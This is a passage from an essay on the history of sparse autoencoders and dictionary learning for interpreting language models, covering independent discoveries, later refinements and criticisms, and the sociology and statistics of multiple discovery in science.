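| Yun and colleagues | 2021 | Three papers on word vectors | Olshausen and Chen co-wrote one of the three | Direct descent |
| Fel and colleagues | 2022–2023 | Concept-based explanation of image classifiers | None known | Independent for the decomposition |
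| Whittington and colleagues | 2022 | Energy limits on nerve cells | Conjecture cited them | Independent, but a different problem |
| Conjecture | December 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition*; sparse coding | Comments from Bricken | Common source with Anthropic, independent of the 2017 encoder |
| Yamagiwa and colleagues | 2023 | Independent component analysis | None known | Independent for the decomposition |
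| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023 | Conjecture's report | Sharkey supervised them | Direct descent |
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | *Toy Models of Superposition*; earlier dictionary learning | Bricken had replicated Conjecture's result | Common source; descent from Conjecture possible |
| Klindt and colleagues | October 2023 | Superposition hypothesis | None known | Common source |
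| Tamkin and colleagues | October 2023 | Replacing activations with discrete codes | Tamkin co-wrote Anthropic's paper | Different method, not independent |

If the discovery is defined as what was done in 2023, fitting a sparse autoencoder to a transformer's activations because superposition predicts that this should work, then Conjecture's is the only clear independent discovery. Anthropic's would be a second if its researchers chose the autoencoder before they learned of Conjecture's work, though both teams took the rationale from the same paper. The preprint does not count as another independent discovery under this definition.

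The decomposition alone is a stronger candidate for a multiple discovery. People reached it through sparse coding of word vectors, factorisation of vision activations and independent component analysis, with no known contact between the three lines of work. All three started from standard tools for splitting data into parts, so the independent step was applying such a tool to a network's vectors and finding that people could interpret the result.

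The rationale had one or two independent origins. Elhage and colleagues gave a different argument from Arora and colleagues in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but they may well have known the Arora paper. Bricken and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on *Toy Models*, list it among their forerunners.

Subramanian and colleagues arrived at the encoder in 2017, and Conjecture did so independently in 2022. Anthropic may have been a third. Although the first two came five years apart, they are a stronger case of multiple discovery than the two papers published within weeks of each other in 2023.

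## Refinements found more than once, and doubts about the method, from 2024

Many more people worked on sparse autoencoders after the two papers of 2023. Most started from nearly the same design and could see the same faults in it. If crowded fields produce more simultaneous discoveries, several groups should have made the same repairs at about the same time. Two of three candidate pairs from 2024 fit this prediction, while the third is a proposal and its follow-up.

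### Why the L1 penalty shrinks its answers

The first fault to attract attention was the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. In a later comment on Conjecture's report, Sharkey wrote that he expected sparse autoencoders to underestimate systematically how strongly features are active, and that private correspondence had confirmed it. A reader who had thought an L1 penalty was exactly right for sparse reconstruction then worked out an example and dropped that view. Suppose an autoencoder has a single feature and must reproduce the number 2, with a loss equal to the squared error plus the size of its answer:

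$$(x - 2)^2 + x .$$

An answer of 2 has no error but a total loss of 2. An answer of 3/2 has a loss of 1/4 + 3/2 = 7/4, which is the minimum, since the derivative $2(x-2) + 1$ is zero there.

A penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ shrinks a feature's strength from its true value $s$ to $s - \lambda/2$, or to zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. Every feature that stays active loses the same amount, so weaker features lose a larger share of their strength. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 2 falls by a quarter, a strength of 1 falls by half, and any strength up to ½ becomes zero.

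Statisticians already knew about this bias. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that it also occurs in the lasso, a regression method from 1996 that uses an L1 penalty. The bias may have considerably worsened results in language models. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, cite a result from the 2023 preprint in which replacing the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with an autoencoder's reconstructions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 25 to 40. They blame shrinkage for the increase and propose fine-tuning some of the autoencoder's parameters after training, with the penalty switched off.

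Anthropic's team was working on the same fault that month. Its *Circuits Updates* for February 2024 describe a penalty of the form $(A/B)\tanh(Bz)$ on each coefficient $z$. Near zero the penalty rises as steeply as an L1 penalty, but for large $z$ it is almost flat, so it barely shrinks strongly active features. Reconstruction improved at a given level of sparsity, often by a wide margin, but the features became much harder to interpret, and some were active on more than 10% of inputs. The team could not fix this and set the idea aside, but welcomed Wright and Sharkey's approach.

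### Two thresholds in one week

On 23 April 2024 Glen Taggart posted a new encoder, described in *ProLU* (2024). Two days later Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced their gated sparse autoencoder on the same forum.

Write $m = W_e(x - b_d)$ for the encoder's readings before it adds its own offset, one number for each hidden unit. The standard encoder computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(m + b)$. A negative $b$ is useful because it keeps the unit at zero when the reading is only a little interference from other features. But the encoder also adds $b$ to the output when the unit is active. Taggart's encoder uses the offset only to decide whether the unit is active:

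$$\mathrm{ProLU}(m, b) = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m > 0 \text{ and } m + b > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a unit has $b = -\tfrac12$, the standard encoder must multiply a feature's strength by 1.5 to give the right answer at strength 1, since 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. At strength 3 it then gives 4 instead of 3. The new encoder gives the right answer at both strengths and still outputs zero for readings below ½. Taggart called the fault inconsistent scaling and changed the encoder to fix it, not to fix shrinkage.

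The DeepMind team started from shrinkage. They reasoned that an encoder does two jobs, detecting which features are active and estimating how strong they are, and that only the first needs a sparsity penalty. They therefore gave each job its own formula:

$$f(x) = \mathbf{1}\!\left[ W_g(x - b_d) + b_g > 0 \right] \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left( W_m(x - b_d) + b_m \right).$$

The first factor is 1 for active units and 0 for the rest. To save parameters, $W_m$ is $W_g$ with each row rescaled. Without that rescaling, and with $b_m$ set to zero, the formula reduces to Taggart's function.

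Training such an encoder is awkward because a small change in the threshold usually leaves the output as it was, so gradient descent gets no signal. Taggart substituted artificial gradients, found one set that worked by trial and error, and derived a justification for it later. Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed the loss instead. With $\pi$ for the quantity inside the square brackets, they minimised

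$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \lVert x - \hat x_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The L1 penalty now applies only to the detector. The last term trains the detector's values to give a decent reconstruction on their own, using a copy of the decoder that this term doesn't update. Taggart had kept the L1 penalty on the outputs, and the DeepMind team noted that this left the problems of L1 unsolved.

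Their gated version needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Correcting shrinkage explained only a small part of this improvement. When they froze an ordinary autoencoder's directions and corrected only the strengths, most of the gap remained, so the new training must also have found better directions. In a small blind study, human raters found the gated version's features about as interpretable as the old ones, with a slight advantage that could have been chance (p = 0.06).

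Rajamanoharan and colleagues thanked Taggart, whose parallel result gave them more confidence in their own, and Taggart mentioned DeepMind's "similar but different" work in the comments. In the same comments, an OpenAI researcher wrote that a team at OpenAI had been working on very similar things and had taken a slightly different route. That route was probably the k-sparse autoencoder of Makhzani and Frey, which OpenAI revived for language models the same year.

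Then another commenter pointed out that the activation function had appeared ten years earlier in *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-adapting Features*. Taggart hadn't seen the paper, apologised for not searching the literature properly, and narrowed the claim to learning a separate threshold for each unit. The DeepMind team compared their encoder to a "jump ReLU" that Erichson and colleagues had published in 2019.

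This is a multiple by Merton's definition. The 2014 paper makes it a stronger one than the two dates in April do, because Taggart and DeepMind started from the same design and were reading the same forum, whereas the 2014 paper had nothing to do with language models. The idea they all found was fairly small, though, since anyone who writes down the standard encoder and asks what its offset is for has most of it.

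### Two Matryoshka autoencoders

The next fault concerns general features and their special cases. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested autoencoders on recognising the first letter of a token, where the right answer is known for every token in the vocabulary. They found hidden units that seemed to have one clear meaning but stayed at zero for some tokens that fitted it. They named the problem feature absorption, and found that changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it.

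The sparsity penalty can make a unit for a general feature miss some of the words it should respond to. Suppose the vector for "Lily" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, the first for female words and the second for the name itself. Two hidden units at strength 1 reproduce it with an L1 total of 2. A single unit whose direction lies halfway between them reproduces it at strength √2, about 1.4. If the dictionary has a unit to spare for "Lily", using that unit alone therefore gives a lower penalty. The unit for female words then stays inactive on "Lily".

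Nabeshima (2024), in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found this in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 directions, one unit responded to female names, "she", "her" and "girl". In a dictionary of 1,000, the closest unit often did not respond to "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own units. Larger dictionaries had no general unit for female names.

Nabeshima's remedy, published in December 2024, was to train the early units in the dictionary to manage without the later ones. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, published the same remedy about a week later. Both replaced the single reconstruction error with a sum:

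$$\sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat x_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat x_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ hidden units only. If the first 2,304 units have to reproduce "Lily" with no unit for that name among them, one of them had better respond to female words in general.

Nabeshima drew most of the lengths $m$ at random for each batch of data and kept a sparsity penalty. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda used five fixed lengths from 2,304 to 36,864 and dropped the penalty, keeping only the largest values across each batch. They also ran a more demanding test, using a 2-billion-parameter Google model and a set of standard benchmarks. At the larger dictionary sizes, their autoencoder's absorption rate was about 0.03, compared with 0.29 for an ordinary autoencoder. It reconstructed activations less accurately, but the language model predicted text about as well from its reconstructions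 as from the ordinary autoencoder's. Nabeshima's autoencoder had a unit that correlated at 0.98 with the lost unit for female words, and it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder 40% of its size.

A commenter on Nabeshima's report doubted that the fix was complete, because it relies on the autoencoder learning the general feature first. If the general feature is active 30% of the time at strength 2, leaving it out adds 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the average squared error. Leaving out a special case active 15% of the time at strength 10 adds 15, so training would probably pick up the special case first and merge the general feature into it. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes how correlated features distort the directions an autoencoder learns, more so in narrow dictionaries. This affects Matryoshka autoencoders because their early units form a narrow dictionary, and the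 paper proposes a modified version to compensate.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda stated that they had worked "independently and in parallel", and were amused that both reports used the same name. A comment under Nabeshima's report supports their account. The commenter had been working on something very similar, planned to publish the following week, and already had results on the same Google model.

Both reports took their shared name, along with the idea of nested losses, from *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, a 2022 paper by Kusupati and colleagues that has nothing to do with sparse autoencoders. Both learned of the fault from Chanin and colleagues. The independent step was noticing that nested losses might repair it, though Bussmann, Leask and Nanda thank someone outside their team for first suggesting this. By the standard applied to the 2023 papers, this is a common source with independent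 execution.

The field is small, and the same people keep appearing in these acknowledgements. Nabeshima had commented on Conjecture's 2022 report before it came out and on Taggart's post in April 2024, and thanked Taggart, Templeton and Logan Smith in his own report. Nanda also co-authored the gated design. In the discussion under Nabeshima's report, the two groups soon discussed how to avoid duplicating each other's work. Within three months, in March 2025, their independent projects had led to a joint paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025).

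### Transcoders

The third pair concerns a limit of the method more than a mistake in it. A sparse autoencoder trained on the output of an MLP layer describes that output, but not how the layer computed it. Tracing a feature back to its causes still means going through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder reads the vector $x$ that enters the layer and learns to predict what comes out, so only the target of the loss changes:

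$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - W_d f(x) - b_d \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) .$$

The transcoder can then replace the layer when researchers trace a computation. Suppose an earlier feature adds the direction (1, 0) to the running total, and a transcoder unit has input weights (0.8, 0.1). At strength 2, the feature contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to the unit's input. The factor of 0.8 is the same for every text.

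Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 include a short note by Templeton, Batson and colleagues on this idea. They had tried three variants, including the transcoder just described. The transcoder produced interpretable features, but they couldn't yet say whether these were better or worse than an ordinary autoencoder's. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, followed on 30 April and called transcoders an "occasionally-discussed variant". The full paper came out on 17 June.

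That paper, Dunefsky and colleagues' *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), describes the idea as proposed but not explored by Templeton and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. This slightly understates the January note, which reported experiments, but it shows that Dunefsky and colleagues built on a published suggestion and did not reach the idea independently. Their contribution was to test it properly. If there was a multiple discovery here, it was between the two earlier proposals, Li's in 2023 and Anthropic's a few months later.

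### Readable features in random networks

Most of these comparisons assumed that the features are worth having. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (January 2025) tested this by applying sparse autoencoders to Pythia models, from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, after replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. In some versions they kept the trained word embeddings, and in others they randomised those too. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so that even a repeated word gave a different input each time.

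They scored 100 features per autoencoder automatically, much as Cunningham and colleagues had, except that the language model used its explanation of a feature to judge whether the correct tokens had been marked. Features from the random networks scored close to those from the trained ones, and the control scored far below both. Several standard measures of reconstruction quality showed the same pattern.

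One possible explanation is that the sparse structure comes from the text itself. If the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums, $x = Dz$, then multiplying them by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse coefficients on different directions. Even random weights would therefore preserve the structure, and small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear layer can preserve it too. They also suggested that random networks might add such structure, but did not determine which effect matters more.

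This weakens the evidence from earlier years. Readable labels had been the main argument for sparse dictionaries since the word intrusion tests of 2015, but it now seems that a network can produce them without having learned anything. It also strengthens the suspicion that features shared by different models, such as the one for German, come from the text the models have in common.

The result does not undermine other evidence. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained networks this spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, whereas in random networks most features stayed tied to one token or a few. Anthropic's January 2024 notes had already reported features in large models that respond to one concept, such as uniqueness, in many languages. Nothing in a network with random weights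 and embeddings would bring translations of a word together. The objection also does not apply to tests in which researchers change a feature and watch the output, because a random network predicts text too badly for its output to change in a meaningful way.

### Comparison with simpler tools

Another criticism is that, whether or not the features are real, they are less useful than simpler alternatives. *Feature Hedging* states that sparse autoencoders "consistently underperform supervised baselines", meaning classifiers trained on labelled examples of the target concept. Google DeepMind's team, which had designed the gated version, published negative results in March 2025. Simple linear probes had done better than sparse autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the team gave the method lower priority.

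People who still favour the method can reasonably answer that better designs could fix its poor results. *Feature Hedging* takes this view, and suspects that the mixing of correlated features is one of the main causes. They may be right, but a repair that improves one measure can't be assumed to improve the others. The tanh penalty improved the usual scores but made the features worse. The Matryoshka design reduced absorption, but it worsened reconstruction and had mixed results on interpretability.

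The better defence of dictionaries is that they do a different job from probes. A probe needs labels, so it can only find what someone has thought to look for, which is why Yun and colleagues turned to dictionary learning in 2021. Labels exist for harmful intent, so a probe should be expected to detect it better than a dictionary. This defence concedes a good deal, since it limits dictionaries to suggesting hypotheses for other tools to confirm.

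### Agreement and shared assumptions

Looking back on the 2022 report, Sharkey had doubts too. He thought that sparse autoencoders find directions that can be separated in the data, which are not necessarily the units the network uses, and that the features were probably too fine-grained. Anthropic's team had encountered this problem before working on language models, in early trials on handwritten digits. The features looked like templates for different ways of drawing each digit, and they raised the probability of the right answer. But the team saw no clear sign that they were the network's true features rather than clusters of similar images. Accurate reconstruction required either about as many features as there were images or many features active at once.

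All the designs in this section keep the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders "bake in" sparsity and linearity, but add that a sparse, faithful and readable description would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false. Where the assumption fails, groups that share it can reach the same wrong conclusion.

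Anthropic's notes show how with an example in which one neuron represents three mutually exclusive features, taking the value 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. The next layer can tell them apart by computing the three scores $x$, $3x - 3$ and $5x - 8$ and picking the largest. The scores are 1, 0 and −3 at 1, then 2, 3 and 2 at 2, and 3, 6 and 7 at 3, so the largest score identifies the right feature each time. A standard autoencoder cannot give B its own unit, because the input to each hidden unit rises or falls steadily with $x$, so a unit that is active at 2 must also be active at 1 or at 3. The threshold encoders of April 2024 have the same limitation. Ten teams could train these autoencoders on that neuron and all report one feature of varying strength, which would be correct by their own measures.

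Anthropic found a real neuron like this, which responded weakly to personal pronouns and strongly to the "m" of "diplomacy". They had forced the model to be extremely sparse, so ordinary models may seldom do this. Agreement among sparse autoencoders of this kind couldn't show how often they do, however many agreed. That would take a method that doesn't assume sums of directions, or a test of how the network later uses the values.

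## What multiple discovery can and cannot show

Agreement between groups that share a method is weak evidence that their result is true, but it may still be evidence that the discovery was likely to be made around that time. For sparse dictionary methods, the strength of that evidence depends partly on how often such coincidences happen by chance and on why people chose to study this case.

### Inventions that were due

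In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Kelly (2010) recounts in *Convergence* that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men had each claimed to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to railways. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether railways and electric motors had not made the electric railway inevitable. According to AcaWiki's short summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they held that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on a single inventor, but that nobody can know it in advance.

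Merton stated the preconditions more fully in 1963. Discoveries become "virtually inevitable", he wrote, when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Attention matters because an idea can be within reach for years while nobody is looking for it. Merton also noticed that the theory was itself an example of multiple discovery, since Macaulay, Comte and Engels, among many others, had remarked on it before him.

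Two years earlier Merton had gone further, proposing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other people made them again. On this view, a singleton is usually a discovery that others would have made if someone hadn't published it first. Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), recounts that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in 1876 a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray. Had Bell filed a year earlier, Gray might have dropped the project, and the telephone would now look like a singleton.

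The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the *London Review of Books*, finds one of Merton's arguments for this fairly plausible. Scientists worry a great deal about priority, which suggests that they expect someone else to make the same discovery soon. Brooke also suggests that the pattern appeals to philosophers because it seems to support a simple picture of science in which facts pile up until the discovery becomes irresistible.

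Merton's claim is hard to refute, however. Multiples support it directly, and its defenders can explain any singleton by saying that rivals gave up when they heard of the discovery. Some rivals surely do, but finding out how many requires looking at unfinished work rather than a list of successes.

### Discoveries that nobody else was near

In 1972 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent described a different kind of case, the premature discovery, which contemporaries cannot connect to accepted knowledge and so leave unused. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity are the usual example. Another is Barbara McClintock's finding, from crosses of maize in the 1940s, that some genetic elements move around the chromosomes. Geneticists were then mapping the fixed positions of genes, and most dismissed her interpretation until molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s.

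A premature discovery can still be made more than once. Several scientists rediscovered Mendel's laws decades after he found them, so biology would probably have had the laws at about the same time without him. Not every neglected discovery is premature. Subramanian and colleagues' 2017 sparse autoencoder fitted easily into accepted work on word vectors, and Conjecture's team probably overlooked it only because they didn't know that work.

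In 2024 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked readers of the forum LessWrong for *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, meaning discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He thought researchers who want their work to make a difference should study these, because a discovery changes little if someone else would soon have made it. His own suggestions were Shannon's information theory, special relativity, penicillin and Pasteur's work on germs. The closest work to Shannon's that he knew of was Nyquist's, which was 20 years older and had none of the core ideas.

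The replies in the LessWrong copy of *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* show how hard it is to settle such cases. One contributor quoted Einstein's opinion that special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905, and offered general relativity as a better example. The only people who came close to general relativity, Nordström and Hilbert, were arguably following Einstein's work. Another contributor had asked two language models for candidates and removed general relativity from the list because it was a known multiple discovery. These exchanges are informal, and some of the history comes from memory or from language models, so they are better as a source of candidates than as evidence.

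One reply proposed ways to verify a singleton. The discoverer's close peers might all say that none of them was near the discovery, although they could be saying so out of politeness, or be unaware of what their students were about to find. A lost proof might turn up after 40 years and immediately count as a major advance. Or a neglected field might start producing results as soon as someone paid for a large institute, but such a singleton would have lacked money and labour more than insight.

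A single discovery can also lead to a multiple discovery. Green fluorescent protein was found in a curiosity-driven study of how jellyfish produce light, and the contributor who raised this example knew of nobody else close to finding it. But when biologists wanted a marker they could see under a microscope, several laboratories tried the protein at the same time. The technique was due by then, but only because one unusual project had already supplied the protein, which someone looking only at those laboratories could miss. *Toy Models of Superposition* may have played a similar part for sparse autoencoders.

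### Whether it was the same discovery

Critics of the lists object that many entries are not one discovery made several times. One entry, "The application of electricity to the railroad," covers any electrically driven rail vehicle, whatever its source of current and whether or not it could carry paying passengers. The usual definitions allow such entries. Ione's encyclopedia article *Multiple Discovery* (1999) requires only that people independently express a "similar" theory, form, model or invention.

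The light bulb is on most lists of multiple discoveries, with Edison, Swan and the Russian inventor Lodygin as claimants. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion nevertheless suggested Edison as a sole inventor, because he solved the problems of a complete, sellable lighting system together, while others had worked on parts of it. These descriptions can both be right, since the lamp had several inventors but the whole system may have had only one. Special relativity is a similar case. Lorentz and Poincaré had much of the mathematics, and Einstein said his own new step was realising that it concerned space and time in general, not just electromagnetism.

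The more broadly a discovery is described, the more discoverers it will have. This doesn't make narrow descriptions better, but any conclusion must be about what was counted. Six independent inventions of the electric railway suggest that some electric railway was due, but they don't show whether any particular design was. Similarly, the number of independent discoveries of the sparse dictionary decomposition is weak evidence about whether the complete method of 2023 was due.

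### How often researchers collide

A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries made only once. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that start from a whole population of papers, projects or patents. The oldest is Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics. Of these, 63% said that someone had anticipated their work at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being anticipated over a whole project was about 2.5%.

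Hill and Stein (2020) observed such collisions directly in structural biology. Researchers who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape normally submit the finished model to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore use the deposits to identify when two teams had independently worked on closely related proteins, even if one published first. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Being beaten hurt teams less than scientists believe. Most of the losing teams still published, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations than the winners'.

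Michaël Bikard looked for simultaneous discoveries through citations instead. If later papers repeatedly cite the same two articles together in the same brackets, they are probably crediting both with the same finding. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The two articles in a pair tend to have similar wording and to come out close together, often back to back in the same issue of a journal. Bikard writes in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine, that some of these "paper twins" are more alike than others.

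PubMed holds 29.3 million papers, or about 2,700 for each pair, but this ratio doesn't measure how often multiple discovery happens. As Clancy points out, the method can detect a pair only if both articles have at least five citations and at least three papers that cite them together are available in full. It also identifies articles that share credit, which doesn't quite show that their authors had no contact.

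Patents give the lowest estimate of how common multiple discovery is. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to whoever had invented first, so competing claims led to a formal ruling. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds counted 1,329 rulings between 1998 and 2014. Even if every ruling involved a true multiple discovery, the total would be about 0.02% of the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period.

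Clancy uses these rates to ask what would happen if a discoverer had dropped the idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2% to 3% each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.98²⁰ to 0.97²⁰, or 67% to 54%. A second discoverer within two decades is therefore less likely than not for a randomly chosen paper.

Important ideas probably attract more rival discoverers. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and papers on contested proteins received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If an important idea has a 10% chance each year of being published by a rival, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery within 20 years is 12%. Clancy concludes that science has plenty of backup for ideas whose importance is clear in advance, and much less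 for those whose importance becomes clear only later.

He admits that the yearly chance may not stay constant. Wars offer a partial check, because they cut scientists off from one another's results. After the First World War broke out, citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the topics of the two sides' papers grew steadily less alike. If most results had a quick second discoverer, the two sides should have gone on finding the same things. The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

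### Multiples from chance alone

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued from the 1970s on that chance could account for much of the pattern that others had put down to the spirit of the age. His models use the Poisson distribution, which describes how many times an event happens when it has many small, independent chances of happening. If an idea has $\mu$ independent discoverers on average, the probability that it has exactly $k$ is

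$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!} .$$

If the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, an idea has no discoverer with probability $e^{-1}$, about 37%. It has exactly one with the same probability, and two or more in the remaining 26% of cases. Of the ideas that anyone finds, 26 out of 63, or 42%, are therefore multiples. A long list of multiples doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable, because multiples can be very common even when more than a third of ideas go unfound.

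The table adds two other means, both invented for comparison. A mean of 0.2 represents an idea that needs a rare insight, and a mean of 2 represents one that only needs people to work on it.

| Average number of discoverers | Nobody finds it | One discoverer | Two | Three or more | Multiples among ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 16% | 1.6% | 0.11% | 10% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 18% | 8% | 42% |
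| 2 | 14% | 27% | 27% | 32% | 69% |

Simonton could also point out that the lists contain many more discoveries with two discoverers than with three, and still fewer with four. A low mean produces this pattern. With a mean of one, pairs outnumber triples by three to one, and triples outnumber quadruples by four to one. With a mean of five, which is closer to what we would expect if discoveries were inevitable, quadruples would be more common than pairs. Merton's supporters can reply that the lists undercount discoverers because the first publication stops other people from finishing.

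The same effect explains why Hill and Stein's 2.9% is so far below the 42% for a mean of one. Their figure counts only rivals who had already done the work when the first paper appeared, whereas the means in the table include everyone who would have made the discovery if no one else had published it first. Converting 2.9% directly to a mean, without allowing for this difference, gives only about 0.06.

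If three or more groups have found an idea independently, the evidence favours "waiting for hands" over "rare insight" by about 280 to 1. The probability of that many discoveries is 32.3% under the first hypothesis, where the mean is 2, and 0.115% under the second, where it is 0.2. For two or more independent discoverers, the ratio is 34 to 1.

If all three groups took the idea from one source, there was only one arrival. We then know only that somebody found the idea, which has a probability of 86% under the higher mean and 18% under the lower one, so the ratio drops to about 5 to 1. It would drop further, to 1.7 to 1, if we could be sure that nobody else would ever have arrived. The same three papers can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on what the groups had read. For the full method of 2023, which had one clear independent arrival and a possible second, the ratios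 of 5 and 34 are more relevant than 280.

A high mean number of discoverers, even a well-supported one, doesn't show that an idea was easy to find. The mean is the number of people in a position to find the idea multiplied by each person's chance of finding it. A thousand people with a 0.2% chance each give a mean of 2, and so do four people with a 50% chance each. The counts of discoverers would look almost the same. But doubling the mean would take another thousand people in the first case and only four in the second, provided the new four were as well prepared as the original four.

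### A case chosen because it was a multiple

The probability that an idea needed only someone to do the work depends on how common such ideas are, as well as on the ratio of 280 to 1. Imagine a field with 1,000 ideas that need a rare insight and ten that need only someone to do the work. By chance, about one of the 1,000 and about three of the ten will have three or more discoverers. A historian who searches the field for such multiple discoveries will find about four, and the odds that any one of them needed only someone to do the work are about 3 to 1.

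The history of sparse dictionaries attracts attention largely because several groups arrived at them, so it belongs to a sample selected for multiple discovery. It can't show what proportion of ideas in interpretability need only someone to do the work. In the imaginary field, about 820 of the 1,000 difficult ideas have no discoverer and about 160 have only one, so a study of multiples would include none of these.

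Selection also affects the count. Once people regard a case as a multiple, they look for further claimants, and a generous definition lets more of them in. People search less hard for a second inventor of a method that one group published and everyone forgot. Hill and Stein avoided both problems by starting from a nearly complete register of proteins, regardless of how many teams worked on each. A comparable study of interpretability would have to start from a list of ideas chosen before anyone checked how many groups had come up with each one, and no such study seems to exist.

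### How long the next discoverer would have taken

It is often useful to ask how much later a discovery would have come without a particular group. Suppose four groups work on a problem independently. Each succeeds once every two years on average, and its monthly chance of success stays the same however long it has been trying. Together they would succeed twice a year on average, so the expected wait is six months. Without one group, they would succeed one and a half times a year on average, and the expected wait would be eight months.

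Losing a group picked in advance therefore delays the discovery by two months on average. Losing the group that actually came first delays it by eight months on average, because on these assumptions that is how much longer the other three would be expected to take. The two figures are consistent, because each group comes first a quarter of the time, and a quarter of eight months is two months. In reality, work brings people closer to an answer, and rivals who started at about the same time have probably done much of that work, so the delay is likely to be shorter than eight months.

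Losing one group delays a discovery less when more groups are working on it. With eight groups, the expected wait rises from 3 months to about 3.4, and with two it rises from 12 months to 24. If only one group is working on the problem, losing it delays the discovery until someone else takes the problem up. Even short delays can add up if important discoveries have to come in sequence. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion observed that making one of them a year early would then bring all the later ones forward by a year.

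In Merton's scheme, a genius is "the functional equivalent of a considerable array" of less talented scientists, as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Suppose that one of the four groups succeeds on average every six months instead of every two years. The expected wait is then about 3.4 months, and it returns to eight months without that group. In this model, four ordinary groups would fully replace that group. But the model assumes that ordinary groups can succeed. If the idea depends on something that none of them knows, their rate is zero, and adding more of them does not shorten the wait.

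If all four groups could begin only after reading a certain paper, and that paper had come out a year later, each of them would have started a year later. Losing any one group would still have delayed the discovery by only a couple of months. The number of groups that followed the paper doesn't show how long someone else would have taken to write it.

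## Why the method took hold in 2023

Yun and colleagues released their dictionary for BERT in March 2021, about 17 months before *Toy Models of Superposition*. As far as published work shows, nobody in those months fitted a dictionary with more directions than dimensions to a transformer in order to explain it. Within 13 months of *Toy Models*, two teams had done so. The delay may have occurred because too few people were working on the problem, because they had no reason to expect success, or because the field had few models that anyone badly wanted to explain and few tools for explaining them. These explanations lead to different predictions about who should have succeeded, and when.

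### Too few people

By 2021 almost everything the method required already existed. Olshausen and Field had published the algebra in 1996, FISTA dated from 2009, and Subramanian and colleagues had trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2017. The BERT experiment had taken two days on one home graphics card. Small teams could do the work; the BERT paper had four authors and Conjecture's report had three. Conjecture's researchers got weak results on a language model, but they still thought they could probably find out what had gone wrong without a major research effort, and train dictionaries almost as large as was practical without a major engineering effort.

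Few people were doing this kind of work, however. Anthropic (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes internally. Anthropic's own team accounted for 17 of them and had hired ten people during 2023.

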